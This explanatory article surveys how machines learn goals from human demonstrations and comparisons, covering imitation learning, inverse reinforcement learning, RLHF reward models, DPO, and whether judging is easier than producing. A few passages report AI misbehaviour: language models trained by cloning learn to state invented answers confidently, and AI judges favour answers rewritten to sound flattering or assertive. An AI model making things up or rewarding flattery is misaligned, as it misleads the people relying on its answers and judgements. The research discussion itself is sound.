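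In their experiments, task length made little difference to how well policies copied a simulated walking robot or an Atari player. But the experts they copied were also policies, trained by RL, and a neural network can probably imitate those more exactly than it can imitate a person.

Imitation is also difficult for robots because motor commands are continuous, so a copy is almost never exactly right, and some machines magnify small errors. If a tilt of a thousandth of a degree grows by 10% at each step, it reaches nearly 14 degrees after 100 steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proved that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when predicting the expert's actions is an ordinary learning problem. When the machine may be unstable, no method of learning from the demonstrations avoids this in the worst case, and longer demonstrations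 don't help.

### Inferring the goal from the behaviour

A drone that knew the hiker wanted to stay on the trail could work out how to return to it, even from a place the hiker never went. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to give the machine that kind of knowledge. It looks for a reward function R under which the demonstrator's policy π* earns at least as much as any other policy π:

J_R(π*) ≥ J_R(π) for every π

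A goal is often simpler to describe than the behaviour that achieves it, and it can carry over to new surroundings.

Too many rewards make the demonstrator's policy optimal. Ng and Russell described the whole set in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, the set always includes a reward of zero everywhere. Under that reward every policy earns zero, so the demonstrator's policy is as good as any other, and the machine learns nothing about what to do.

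Several plausible rewards can explain the same demonstration. If a cook always cracks eggs on the edge of the pan, the machine might infer a reward for cooked eggs, for hitting the pan, or for moving the hand along that exact path. These rewards would lead to different behaviour only in another kitchen, such as one where the pan has no suitable edge. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't determine the reward.

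Researchers have added rules for choosing among the candidate reward functions. Ng and Russell preferred the one under which the demonstrator's behavior beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Later methods assumed that people make mistakes at random and that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. But human errors often follow a pattern. If someone puts off saving for retirement every month, a machine could conclude that she doesn't want a pension.

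*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that this problem is deeper than the others. It describes a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, meaning all the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. The planner turns the reward into behaviour π, so p(R) = π. An observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R.

Suppose a cook burns the egg every morning. The natural explanation is that he wants a soft egg and gets distracted. But at least three others fit everything he does:

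- He wants nothing, and his planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward.
- He wants to do exactly what he does at each moment, and always succeeds.
- He wants to avoid exactly what he does at each moment, and always fails.

Watching the cook for longer can't rule these explanations out, because each one reproduces his behaviour in every situation. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Once the machine has a description of his behaviour, a reward of 1 for whatever he does takes only a short extra line of code, while a realistic account of his tastes and lapses of attention takes much more. Reversing both his goal and his planning in the realistic account gives another explanation of about the same complexity. A machine that adopted it would pursue the opposite of what he wants.

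Part of this argument is informal, since it relies on measuring simplicity in a "reasonable" programming language. Its practical force is also limited, because people often agree when they interpret one another's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions about how goals lead to behaviour. A machine needs some of those assumptions too, and it can't learn them from observation alone.

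Comparisons have the same problem, because choosing a clip is also behaviour. A person who always picks the worse clip by mistake makes the same choices as one who prefers it. RLHF relies on the assumption that people usually choose what they want. This is more plausible for a choice between two short clips than for a long demonstration, and if it holds, comparisons can narrow down the reward further than demonstrations do.

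### Tasks that are hard to demonstrate

Learning from demonstrations requires someone who can provide good ones, and people often can't do that for a robot with many joints. Even when the robot is easy to control, they may not demonstrate what they want. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that people prefer a self-driving car to be more timid than their own driving, so a car that copied its owner perfectly would drive too aggressively for them.

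Bıyık and colleagues still recommend starting with demonstrations to get a rough idea of the goal, then asking for comparisons to settle the details.

A better interface can also make a task easier to demonstrate. In *An Extensible Interactive Interface for Agent Design*, Rahtz, Fang and colleagues (2019) used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player rotates a spacecraft and fires its engine to land it gently between two flags. The spacecraft tips over easily with the original controls, so good demonstrations are hard to give. The team spent about an hour training four simpler skills: steadying the craft, moving left, moving right, and dropping with the engine off. At each step, the user watched a short simulation of what each skill would do and picked one. With these controls, 80% of demonstrations ended in a landing.

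Eight such demonstrations, which took about 15 minutes, were enough to train a policy that landed more than 90% of the time. The user demonstrated the task by judging short clips, and Rahtz and colleagues treated each choice of skill as a set of comparisons with the skills the user had rejected. They did this instead of behavioural cloning because cloned policies had often performed much worse than the demonstrations in early experiments.

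### Rare actions that decide the task

An agent can copy demonstrations that show a task perfectly well and still fail to do what the task is meant to achieve. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) proposed a contest with four tasks in the video game Minecraft that are hard to capture in a reward function. In one, the agent starts in steep hills with two buckets of water and has to make a waterfall, then take a scenic photograph of it. It takes the photograph by throwing a snowball.

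The organisers supplied recordings of people doing this, along with an agent trained on them by behavioural cloning. The agent learned to walk up to waterfalls but usually did not make one. Shah and colleagues attributed this to how rarely people place water in the recordings, where it is a tiny fraction of all actions.

The game records 20 actions a second. If a player empties a bucket once in a two-minute demonstration, that step is one action in 2,400. A policy could copy every other action exactly, with an error rate of 0.04%, and still never make a waterfall. The loss function gives that step no special weight, although the task depends on it. A person comparing two videos would notice at once which agent had made a waterfall.

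More demonstrations would contain more examples of placing water, but the proportion would stay about the same. A programmer could give those steps extra weight, but only after working out which actions matter, which is already part of specifying the goal. The organisers judged the contest by human comparisons but expected the winning entries to also use the demonstrations, because an RL agent that has never seen a bucket emptied may take a very long time to discover it by chance.

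### The demonstrator's skill as a ceiling

Behavioural cloning trains a machine to copy the demonstrator's behaviour, including its faults. Inverse reinforcement learning could do better, since a machine that inferred a clumsy player's goal could pursue it more skilfully. In practice, most methods choose a reward that makes the demonstrations look nearly optimal. If the player is slow, a reward that favours slow play will fit the data well, and a policy trained on it will be slow too.

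*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) got past this limit by ranking the demonstrations. Its method, T-REX, starts with poor demonstrations ordered from worst to best. It trains a neural network to give each situation a reward so that better demonstrations earn a higher total, and then trains a policy on that reward by RL. For example, three attempts at running that cover one, two and four metres are all poor, but their order suggests that distance is what matters. A policy trained to maximise distance can then run much further than four metres.

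Any pair of demonstrations of unequal rank also rules out the reward of zero everywhere, because that reward would give both the same total.

In the tests with simulated robots, the demonstrations came from an RL agent at various early stages of training. In the hardest cases, the researchers used only the nine worst demonstrations. They cut the demonstrations into 50-step pieces and trained the reward networks on 5,000 random pairs of pieces, assuming that the piece from the better demonstration was the better one. Across these robots and a set of Atari games, the resulting policies often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration.

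The robot experiments ranked attempts by their true score, so they didn't test how well people would rank them. But the method still worked when the ranking contained substantial errors. It could also learn without anyone judging the attempts, by assuming that a novice's later attempts were generally better than earlier ones.

T-REX weakens the claim that demonstrations limit a machine to human skill, but it does so by adding the information that comparisons provide. Brown and colleagues describe it as a form of preference-based learning. They trained the reward network much as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017, but needed only an initial ranking, while the earlier method collected judgements throughout training.

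Extrapolation is also risky. Running further is always better in these tasks, but many goals can be overshot. If someone ranks five undercooked eggs by how well done they are, extrapolating from that ranking leads towards a burnt one.

### Copying writers who know more than the model

For language models, a skilled demonstrator can be a problem for a different reason. John Schulman, the lead developer of ChatGPT, said in an April 2023 talk that one reason language models make things up is that behavioural cloning can teach them to do it (Berkeley News, *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*).

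The Decoder reports his example of a training question about the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If the model learned the correct answer, "Solo", earlier in its training, the demonstration teaches it to state what it has learned. If it didn't, the same demonstration teaches it to name a film whether or not it has learned the answer. Wrong answers in the demonstrations can also cause the opposite error, teaching a model to withhold things it has learned.

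The loss is the same in both cases, and the person writing the answer usually can't tell which one applies. *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, traces the problem to the same gap between what the demonstrator knows and what the model knows. For example, a doctor may write a confident diagnosis after looking at an X-ray. A model that learns to copy the diagnosis from the patient's description alone also learns to be confident without the X-ray.

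One remedy is to test which questions the model answers correctly and write "I don't know" as the demonstrated answer to the others. But that means examining the model's own answers first, which makes demonstrations less simple to use. Feedback on those answers deals with the problem more directly, because a judge can mark down a confident guess, though only if the judge can tell that it is wrong.

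### What demonstrations can do for language models

Demonstrations nevertheless turned out to be surprisingly effective. *LIMA* (2023) trained a language model, also called LIMA, on about a thousand carefully chosen questions and answers, with no preference training. The model's answers were generally better than those of Alpaca, which had trained on 52 times as much data, and, by a smaller margin, those of OpenAI's DaVinci003, which had been through RLHF. They were at least as good as those of Google's Bard 58% of the time, but generally worse than those of Claude and GPT-4.

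The result shows that a small set of good examples can turn a model that only continues text into a useful assistant. That fits Schulman's argument if the examples mostly taught the model how to present what it had already learned. The result doesn't show that demonstrations beat RLHF, because LIMA and DaVinci003 also started from different models.

LIMA was weaker at refusing harmful requests. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It did worst when the intent was implicit. A thousand examples can't include every harmful request, and a demonstration of a good answer doesn't show the model which similar answers would be bad.

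The demonstrator can also be another model. DeepSeek trained smaller models on answers generated by R1, and one of them reasoned better than a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained with large-scale RL. Copying a stronger model takes little compute, and the smaller model is limited by the stronger model's skill instead of a human's. But the stronger model must get its ability from some other kind of training, and R1 got much of its ability from RL with verifiable rewards. Schulman's warning also applies here, because a large model usually has knowledge that a small one lacks.

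Recent theory further supports demonstrations. A maths problem may have millions of correct solutions that differ in method or wording, and the model needs to produce only one. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) point out that Foster and colleagues' guarantee requires the demonstrator's policy to come from a limited set, so in effect the model has to be able to capture how a particular demonstrator writes. They assume instead that the *marking scheme*, the rule for which answers are correct, comes from a limited set.

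Under this assumption, standard training on the logarithmic loss can fail, because it trains the model to match how often the demonstrator gives each correct answer. Joshi and colleagues designed a different method that needs a number of demonstrations proportional to log|ℛ| / ε if the demonstrator is always right. Here |ℛ| is the number of possible marking schemes and ε is how far the model's accuracy may fall below the demonstrator's. The model never sees a mark. It also doesn't have to identify the correct scheme, so the method avoids the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning. But the method only guarantees that the model will nearly match the demonstrator, not that it will do better.

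A model needs many more demonstrations to learn from someone who makes mistakes. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) gives the example of a question with two possible answers, where the demonstrator gives the right one slightly more than half the time. If she is right 52% of the time, a model that has to come within one percentage point of her accuracy must work out which answer she favours. The number of demonstrations this takes grows as 1/ε², where ε is the allowed gap in accuracy. For ε = 0.01, that is 10,000 demonstrations, leaving out constant factors.

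If the model may give two answers and only the better one counts, it can give both. Chakraborty and Ma proved that allowing two or more answers reduces the growth to 1/ε in general, or 100 in this example, however unreliable the demonstrator is. In practice, somebody still has to recognise which answer is right.

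## How does a machine learn a goal from comparisons?

To learn from comparisons, a machine has to turn hundreds or thousands of separate choices into a reward function. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano and colleagues did this with three processes running at once:

1. The policy acts in a game or simulator, and an RL algorithm adjusts it to earn more reward. The rewards come from the current reward model.
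2. The system cuts pairs of clips from the resulting trajectories, each one to two seconds long, and a person says which clip is better.
3. The system refits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far, and the policy's next rewards come from the new version.

The first clips show a policy that acts at random, so people begin by choosing between bad attempts. As the policy improves, the clips show better behaviour and the choices become more demanding. People compare clips less often as training goes on, but they continue throughout because early comparisons don't cover situations that only a more skilled policy reaches.

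The contractors who judged the standard tasks could choose either clip, call a tie, or press "can't tell". Their instructions were to pick the clip in which "better things happen", regardless of how the agent got into its situation. The instructions also defined "better". For the one-legged robot, moving right mattered most, and height broke ties. These runs therefore tested whether comparisons can convey a goal that researchers had already put into words. The backflip is better evidence that the method works for a goal without a ready-made reward.

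Christiano and colleagues also removed other clues to the goal. They blacked out the score on the Atari screens and let an attempt continue after a robot fell over, because ending it would have hinted that falling is bad.

### Turning choices into rewards

The reward model gives a number to each step of a clip. Call the totals for two clips R₁ and R₂. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

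P₁ = exp(R₁) / ( exp(R₁) + exp(R₂) )

This is the *Bradley-Terry model*, published in 1952. Chess ratings work similarly. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

Suppose the totals are 2.0 and 0.8. The difference is 1.2, so the formula gives P₁ = 0.77. But people sometimes press the wrong key, even when one clip is obviously better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the answer was random, which lowers the prediction to 0.9 × 0.77 + 0.05 = 0.74.

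Training then adjusts the reward model to make the *cross-entropy loss* as small as possible:

loss = − Σ ( μ₁ log P₁ + μ₂ log P₂ )

The sum runs over all the comparisons, and P₂ is 1 − P₁. If the person chose the first clip, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. In the example, the loss is −log 0.74, or about 0.30, if the person agrees with the prediction, and −log 0.26, or about 1.35, if she doesn't. A tie sets both μ₁ and μ₂ to 0.5, so the loss is lowest when the model gives the two clips equal totals. The system throws away the "can't tell" answers.

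The allowance for random answers also limits the loss from a mistaken answer. If the totals differ by 10 and the person presses the wrong key, the loss without the allowance is about 10. With it, the predicted probability of any answer is at least 0.05, so the loss can't exceed 3.0.

A person tells the model which clip is better, but not which moment made it better. If a robot swings its arm and cracks an egg in the preferred clip, that comparison alone can't show whether the person liked the swing or the crack. Another comparison, with a clip in which the arm swings but misses the egg, can show which it was.

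### Choosing which clips to show

The team trained an *ensemble* of three reward models, each on a different random sample of the comparisons, and averaged their scores after putting them on a common scale. A comparison is most useful if its answer isn't already predictable, so the system drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and showed people the pairs on which the three models disagreed most.

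For example, if the models put the first clip's chance of winning at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, a person's answer will correct at least one of them. If they put it at 0.74, 0.75 and 0.76, they have probably learned this kind of pair already.

Disagreement between the models is only a rough guide to which clips are worth asking about. The models may disagree about two clips that are irrelevant to the task, or that a person can't tell apart either. On some tasks, choosing pairs this way did worse than choosing them at random. Christiano and colleagues thought it would be better to estimate how much each answer would improve the result, but left that to later work.

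### Clips against frames, and comparisons against scores

The team also ran *ablations*, removing parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered. On the simulated robots, single frames worked much less well than clips, and matching the clips' results with them would have taken many more comparisons. A still picture of a robot in mid-air doesn't show whether it is jumping or falling.

Longer clips helped more per comparison but less per frame. People needed some time to understand even a very short clip, but for longer clips their judging time grew roughly in proportion to length. The team therefore used the shortest clips in that proportional range. The agent never learned to clear the first level of the game Qbert from human feedback, and Christiano and colleagues suspected that such short clips were confusing out of context.

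In another ablation, the reward model learned to predict each clip's true total reward, supplied by a program, instead of learning from comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on the simulated robots, probably because the rewards varied widely in size. If a stumbling robot earns 2 and a running one earns 200, a model trained to match those numbers is fitted mainly to the largest ones. On the Atari games, where the team had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither method was consistently better.

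The scores in this test were perfect, so the test shows only that comparisons can be easier for a machine to learn from. The team used comparisons mainly because, in their experience, people compare more consistently than they score, especially on the robot tasks and the new behaviours. They gave no measurements of this.

### Are people better at comparing than at rating?

Psychologists had studied both ratings and comparisons for decades. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) traces the research back to Louis Thurstone's work in the 1920s and Rensis Likert's in the 1930s. The usual complaint about ratings is that people use the scale differently. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) warns that this can happen even after careful training, and that the same person's scale can change from one day to the next. Comparisons avoid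 this problem because someone who is asked only which of two pictures looks better doesn't need a scale.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this with seven online tasks, each given to 100 people. Half the tasks' participants, on average, estimated a number for each item, such as the distance between two cities. The others saw the items in pairs and chose the one with the larger number. To make the results comparable, the researchers turned the estimates into choices by checking which item had received the higher one. Five of the tasks had correct answers:

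| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Time comparing | Time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |

The errors are more informative than the times, because the times cover the whole task and pairing the items may have left people with fewer answers to give. If people compared two distances by estimating each and subtracting, asking for the estimates would be just as accurate as asking for the comparison. But they made far fewer mistakes when they compared directly, so they probably used some other method.

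A comparison carries at most one bit of information, while a score from 0 to 100 can carry more than six. Shah and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions about noise, collecting more answers improves both methods at the same rate. Comparisons therefore work better only if they are sufficiently less noisy than scores. They also work badly when the items are far apart, because everyone gives the same answer, which doesn't show how large the gap is. Shah and colleagues recommended trying both formats on a few items with known answers before choosing one.

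In a newer experiment, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the same 15 experts judged the same 150 Chinese paintings both by rating them from 1 to 5 and by comparing pairs. On a measure of agreement from 0 to 1, the experts' rankings scored 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with ratings. The gap tended to be wider for subjective qualities such as artistic conception. The experts made about twelve times as many comparisons as ratings, but comparisons still produced more agreement when the team equalised the numbers.

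The experts compared landscapes only with other landscapes, so their choices couldn't show whether the best landscape was better than the best figure painting. The team put all the rankings on one scale by using paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on.

AI systems now do much of this judging, and they can also be more consistent when they compare. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), two language models judged the same pieces of advice. Their judgements correlated at 0.71 when they compared the pieces directly and at 0.36 when they scored each piece separately. The comparisons also matched the majority of human rankings slightly more often than the scores did.

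But two judges can agree because they share a bias. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote the losing answer in a pair to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering, without improving it. AI judges then changed their preference in about 35% of comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when they scored the answers separately. In another test, both answers followed the instructions equally well. The judges gave them equal scores at least 84% of the time when scoring separately, but called a tie in at most 7% of comparisons, even though ties were allowed.

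Some of that stability may come from scores being too coarse to register a change. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) describes an AI judge of recorded speech that gave a clip nearly the same score after someone added a second of silence at each end. When it compared the two versions, it chose the padded one only 7% of the time. Comparing helps a judge notice small differences, including ones that shouldn't matter.

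People may also attend to different qualities when they see two answers side by side than when they rate each one alone. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) gives this explanation for its finding that annotators' ratings of the same answers in the two formats were inconsistent on 58% of 500 pairs.

The choice between comparisons and ratings depends on what the judgements are for. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) concludes that comparisons need far fewer answers when the aim is a fine-grained ranking. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* notes that a thumbs up or down can be cheaper, and that a comparison is wasted if it turns out to be between the two worst items. Comparisons are most useful for ordering the close contenders that remain after the weak items are ruled out.

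### How much better?

Choosing one answer over another doesn't show how strongly the person preferred it. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) imagine two chatbots. The first corrects a dangerous medical error on one question, an improvement worth 100. The second has better spelling and style on two other questions, improvements worth 0.2 each. The second chatbot wins two of the three comparisons, even though the first is much more valuable overall.

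There is a proof that no algorithm can always find the model a developer prefers from the developer's choices alone. Two developers may agree on which answer to each question is better but disagree on which questions matter most. They would make identical choices, so an algorithm would train the same model for both, even if each wanted a different one.

The Bradley-Terry model infers the strength of a preference from how often people choose each option. If 77% choose the first clip, the gap in reward is 1.2, and if 99% do, it is 4.6. But the gap measures how obvious the difference is, not how much it matters. Nearly everyone will reject an answer with a glaring spelling mistake, and nearly everyone will reject dangerous medical advice, so the formula assigns about the same gap in reward to both improvements. Most datasets also contain only one choice for each pair of answers, so they don't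 directly show how often people prefer one answer to the other.

Whitfill and Slocum asked people how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, for more than 25,000 pairs. In one test, two models differed on three questions, so people could also say which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favoured the model they preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices alone. Participants said naming an amount took only 6 to 10% longer, though they weren't spending real money. When the researchers trained a full chatbot each way, the two versions gave the preferred answer about equally often. When questions were weighted by how much people would pay, the version trained on the amounts did about four percentage points better. Developers often collect choices on a graded scale, which can record some of how strong a preference is,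 but according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), they commonly train on the ranking.

Losing the strength of preferences can also hide a reliable strategy. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, study a model that can't tell in advance which way of answering will suit a question. Suppose it has to use one strategy for three questions, and the answers are worth:

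| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total value | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Unusual | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 |

The careful strategy is the most valuable overall, but it is never the best on any single question. Standard RLHF picks the quick strategy because it wins the most comparisons. This may be a problem for training models to reason, since checking work makes a solution slightly longer and messier even when the check is unnecessary.

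The paper proved that this problem can arise with any method that learns only from preferences, even with unlimited, error-free data. The worst-case loss grows with the number of strategies the model can choose from. The numbers here are chosen to show the problem. A model that can recognise the third kind of question could switch strategies.

### What comparisons settle that demonstrations do not

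Comparisons carry less information than scores, but they can reveal preferences that a demonstration doesn't. A demonstrator shows the machine her favourite behaviour, but not how she would rank the alternatives.

Suppose a kitchen robot can do three things. Each has one number for how good the breakfast is and another for how clean the kitchen is afterwards. The reward multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. Two sets of weights give:

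| Behaviour | Breakfast, cleanliness | Reward with weights (1, 1) | Reward with weights (0.2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 3) | 6 | 3.6 |
| B | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.4 |
| C | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

A is best with either set of weights, so a cook with either goal would always demonstrate A, and the robot couldn't tell the two goals apart however many demonstrations it saw. If A becomes impossible, perhaps because the robot is short of time, it won't know whether to make a decent breakfast and leave a mess (B) or keep the kitchen clean and serve something inedible (C). It can learn which the cook prefers from a single comparison between B and C.

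Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, turned this into a general result. Write Φ(A) for the two numbers that describe A, and w for the weights. As in inverse reinforcement learning, a demonstration of A implies that

w · Φ(A) ≥ w · Φ(X)

for every behaviour X that was possible from the same starting point. A comparison gives a condition of the same form for any two behaviours, including two that are both far from the best. Their Proposition 1 states that with unlimited feedback, comparisons leave a smaller set of possible rewards than demonstrations do. The gain comes from pairs like B and C. If A and B were the only possible behaviours, a demonstration would reveal just as much as a comparison.

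The proposition assumes that people never make mistakes and can compare any two behaviours, including ones that start in different situations. It also leaves out the effort of making comparisons. When Larian and colleagues allowed only five pieces of feedback of each kind, demonstrations narrowed down the reward more than comparisons did. From a demonstration of A, the machine can infer that A is at least as good as both B and C, while a comparison covers only one pair.

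The choice of pairs also matters. In a grid world with lava, randomly chosen pairs of paths rarely differed in whether they touched the lava, so many comparisons gave no information about the most important part of the goal. Having people press an emergency stop worked better, because they tended to press it just before the robot reached the lava.

### What stays undetermined

Even the comparison between B and C doesn't reveal the exact weights. If the cook chooses B, the weights could be (1, 1), (0.6, 1) or (5, 1). All three give the same ranking of A, B and C, but they might rank a new behaviour in another kitchen differently. Larian and colleagues proved that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the weights ambiguous if the behaviours possible there don't vary in all the ways that matter elsewhere. Comparisons in a different kitchen might therefore help to identify the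 weights, while more comparisons in the same kitchen won't.

Comparisons also can't determine the zero point of the reward. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, note that the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change the loss. This is harmless if every attempt lasts equally long. But if the agent can end an attempt early, it gains by prolonging the attempt when the constant is high and by stopping when it is low. The 2017 experiments avoided the problem by not letting attempts vary in length.

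The size of the rewards is also uncertain. If people always prefer one clip to another, a reward gap of 10 between them fits those choices better than a gap of 5, and a gap of 100 fits better still. The limits that programmers put on the reward model then determine the gap, even though nobody expressed a preference that strong.

In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) criticise most existing methods because they pick an arbitrary reward from all those that fit the data. They suggest choosing the action whose worst possible loss is smallest. If the kitchen robot has seen only demonstrations of A and must choose between B and C, choosing C could lose 1 point under the first set of weights, while choosing B could lose 0.6 under the second. The cautious choice is therefore B, provided that a point means the same under both rewards.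 If even the cautious choice could lose too much, the robot needs more feedback before it acts.

A person may not have a single ranking of the options. She may find one drive faster and another safer, and be unable to say which is better. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a "can't decide" answer is useful because it shows where two goals conflict. The 2017 method discards such answers, along with those from people who didn't understand the clip.

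An alternative method learns several rewards at once, such as one for speed and one for safety, and treats "can't compare" as a separate answer. The best fit is harder to find because the loss no longer has a simple bowl shape. The method also produces a range of policies with different trade-offs, so somebody still has to decide how much safety to give up for speed.

### Comparisons for language models

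With a language model, the person compares two answers to the same prompt instead of two clips. The reward model gives each whole answer a score, r(x, y), where x is the prompt and y the answer. The loss for one comparison is

loss = − log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where y⁺ is the chosen answer, y⁻ is the rejected one, and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)). This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, without the allowance for random answers. Developers often generate several answers, select the best and pair it with one of the others. Pukdee and colleagues found that generating more answers makes each comparison clearer but leaves fewer comparisons between middling answers. They recommend many answers per prompt when labels are scarce, and fewer when generating answers is the main cost.

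*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model or RL. Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that it uses the change in an answer's probability as the reward:

r(x, y) = β ( log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a fixed reference model, usually the model before this training, and β is a constant. Training on the loss above with this reward makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. If β is 0.1, and the chosen answer has become twice as likely as under π₀ while the rejected one has become half as likely, the rewards differ by about 0.14 and the predicted preference is 0.53. DPO simplifies the training but gets no more information from each choice. Mohsin and colleagues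 note that a solution with one arithmetic slip can get the same "rejected" label as one that is wrong from the start.

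## Is good behaviour easier to recognise than to produce?

Learning from comparisons works only if people can tell which of two behaviours is better. Christiano and colleagues hoped that people could teach a machine to do things they couldn't do themselves.

The best example in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" is the backflip. The robot is a single simulated leg with three motors, and a person would struggle to work all three fast enough to flip it. But anyone can see whether it has gone over backwards and landed on its foot. The robot learned to flip, land upright and flip again from less than an hour of human judging. According to OpenAI, it practised for about 70 hours of simulated time during that period.

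The researchers taught two other new behaviours in the same way. A simulated two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. In the racing game Enduro, an agent learned to stay level with the other cars instead of overtaking them from about 1,300 comparisons, although changes in the scenery confused it. The Enduro result is weaker evidence for the argument, because a person with a joystick could have demonstrated the behaviour.

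*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* describes it as unclear how anyone would write a reward for such behaviours by hand. But the team did write one for the backflip. It took two hours, and OpenAI published the code, which amounts to

reward = backroll × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × effort + 0.05 × backslide)

In the formula, backroll is how fast the body turns backwards, effort is the power the motors put into the joints, and backslide is how fast the robot moves backwards. Because backroll multiplies everything else, a robot that jumps without turning gets no reward. The formula worked, though OpenAI called the resulting flip "a lot less elegant" than the one learned from comparisons.

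A backflip can be specified with a hand-written formula. Comparing clips was faster and produced a better-looking flip, but this compared only one formula with one set of judgements, and the people who called the result more elegant had also judged the clips. They didn't report trying to demonstrate the flip. Still, the formula has no term for style or a clean landing, while a judge can mark down a clumsy flip without defining clumsiness.

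### Judging a result without knowing how to get it

Leike and colleagues assumed that outcomes are often easier to judge than to produce. "Easier" could mean less labour, fewer insights or, as in computer science, less computation. They presented the assumption as an intuition and did not test it.

Their main argument concerns *credit assignment*, the problem of identifying which earlier actions led to a result. Someone who wins a game of Go may not know which of her moves won it. A demonstrator has to solve this problem because every move she shows should be good, and so does a trainer who scores individual moves. A judge only has to see who won. The RL algorithm then plays many games and learns which moves tend to lead to wins. Similarly, the people judging the backflip didn't need to know when the leg should bend.

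The contractors who judged behaviour in the 2017 experiments still had to assess partial progress, because they saw short clips instead of finished games. In the ordinary version of Enduro, an agent scores by passing other cars, which it rarely manages by driving at random. The contractors tended to prefer clips in which the car was getting closer to passing another, so the agent was rewarded for progress before it scored. This helped it do better than an agent that learned from the real score with the same kind of RL algorithm, although a different algorithm did about as well from the score alone. The contractors could help because anyone can see that catching up with a car comes before passing it. A two-second clip from the middle of a Go game would mean little to someone who didn't understand good play.

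Leike and colleagues also noted an exception to their assumption. Anyone can answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a bridge will hold, but checking the answer can be as much work as answering the question properly. They argued that the assumption holds again if the user also wants an explanation, because following an explanation is typically easier than coming up with one.

This reply works better for some answers than for others. An explanation of why a program contains a bug can point to a single faulty line, but an explanation of why it contains none has to cover the whole program.

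### Problems with quick checks

Many mathematical problems have solutions that are easier to check than to find. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, mentions Sudoku, where a solver has to try many candidates but can check a completed grid easily. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, describes multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers and asking someone to recover them from the product. Finding them is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second.

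Computer scientists have a precise version of this idea. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class NP contains those for which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes. Most experts believe P and NP are different, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, some problems are quick to check but not quick to solve.

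NP contains only problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, so the argument from NP supports the assumption only for those problems. It doesn't show that most of the things people want done can be checked quickly.

Checking can also be harder than producing. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but someone given only the product has no known quick way to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. Any programmer can write a program that eventually stops, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will stop.

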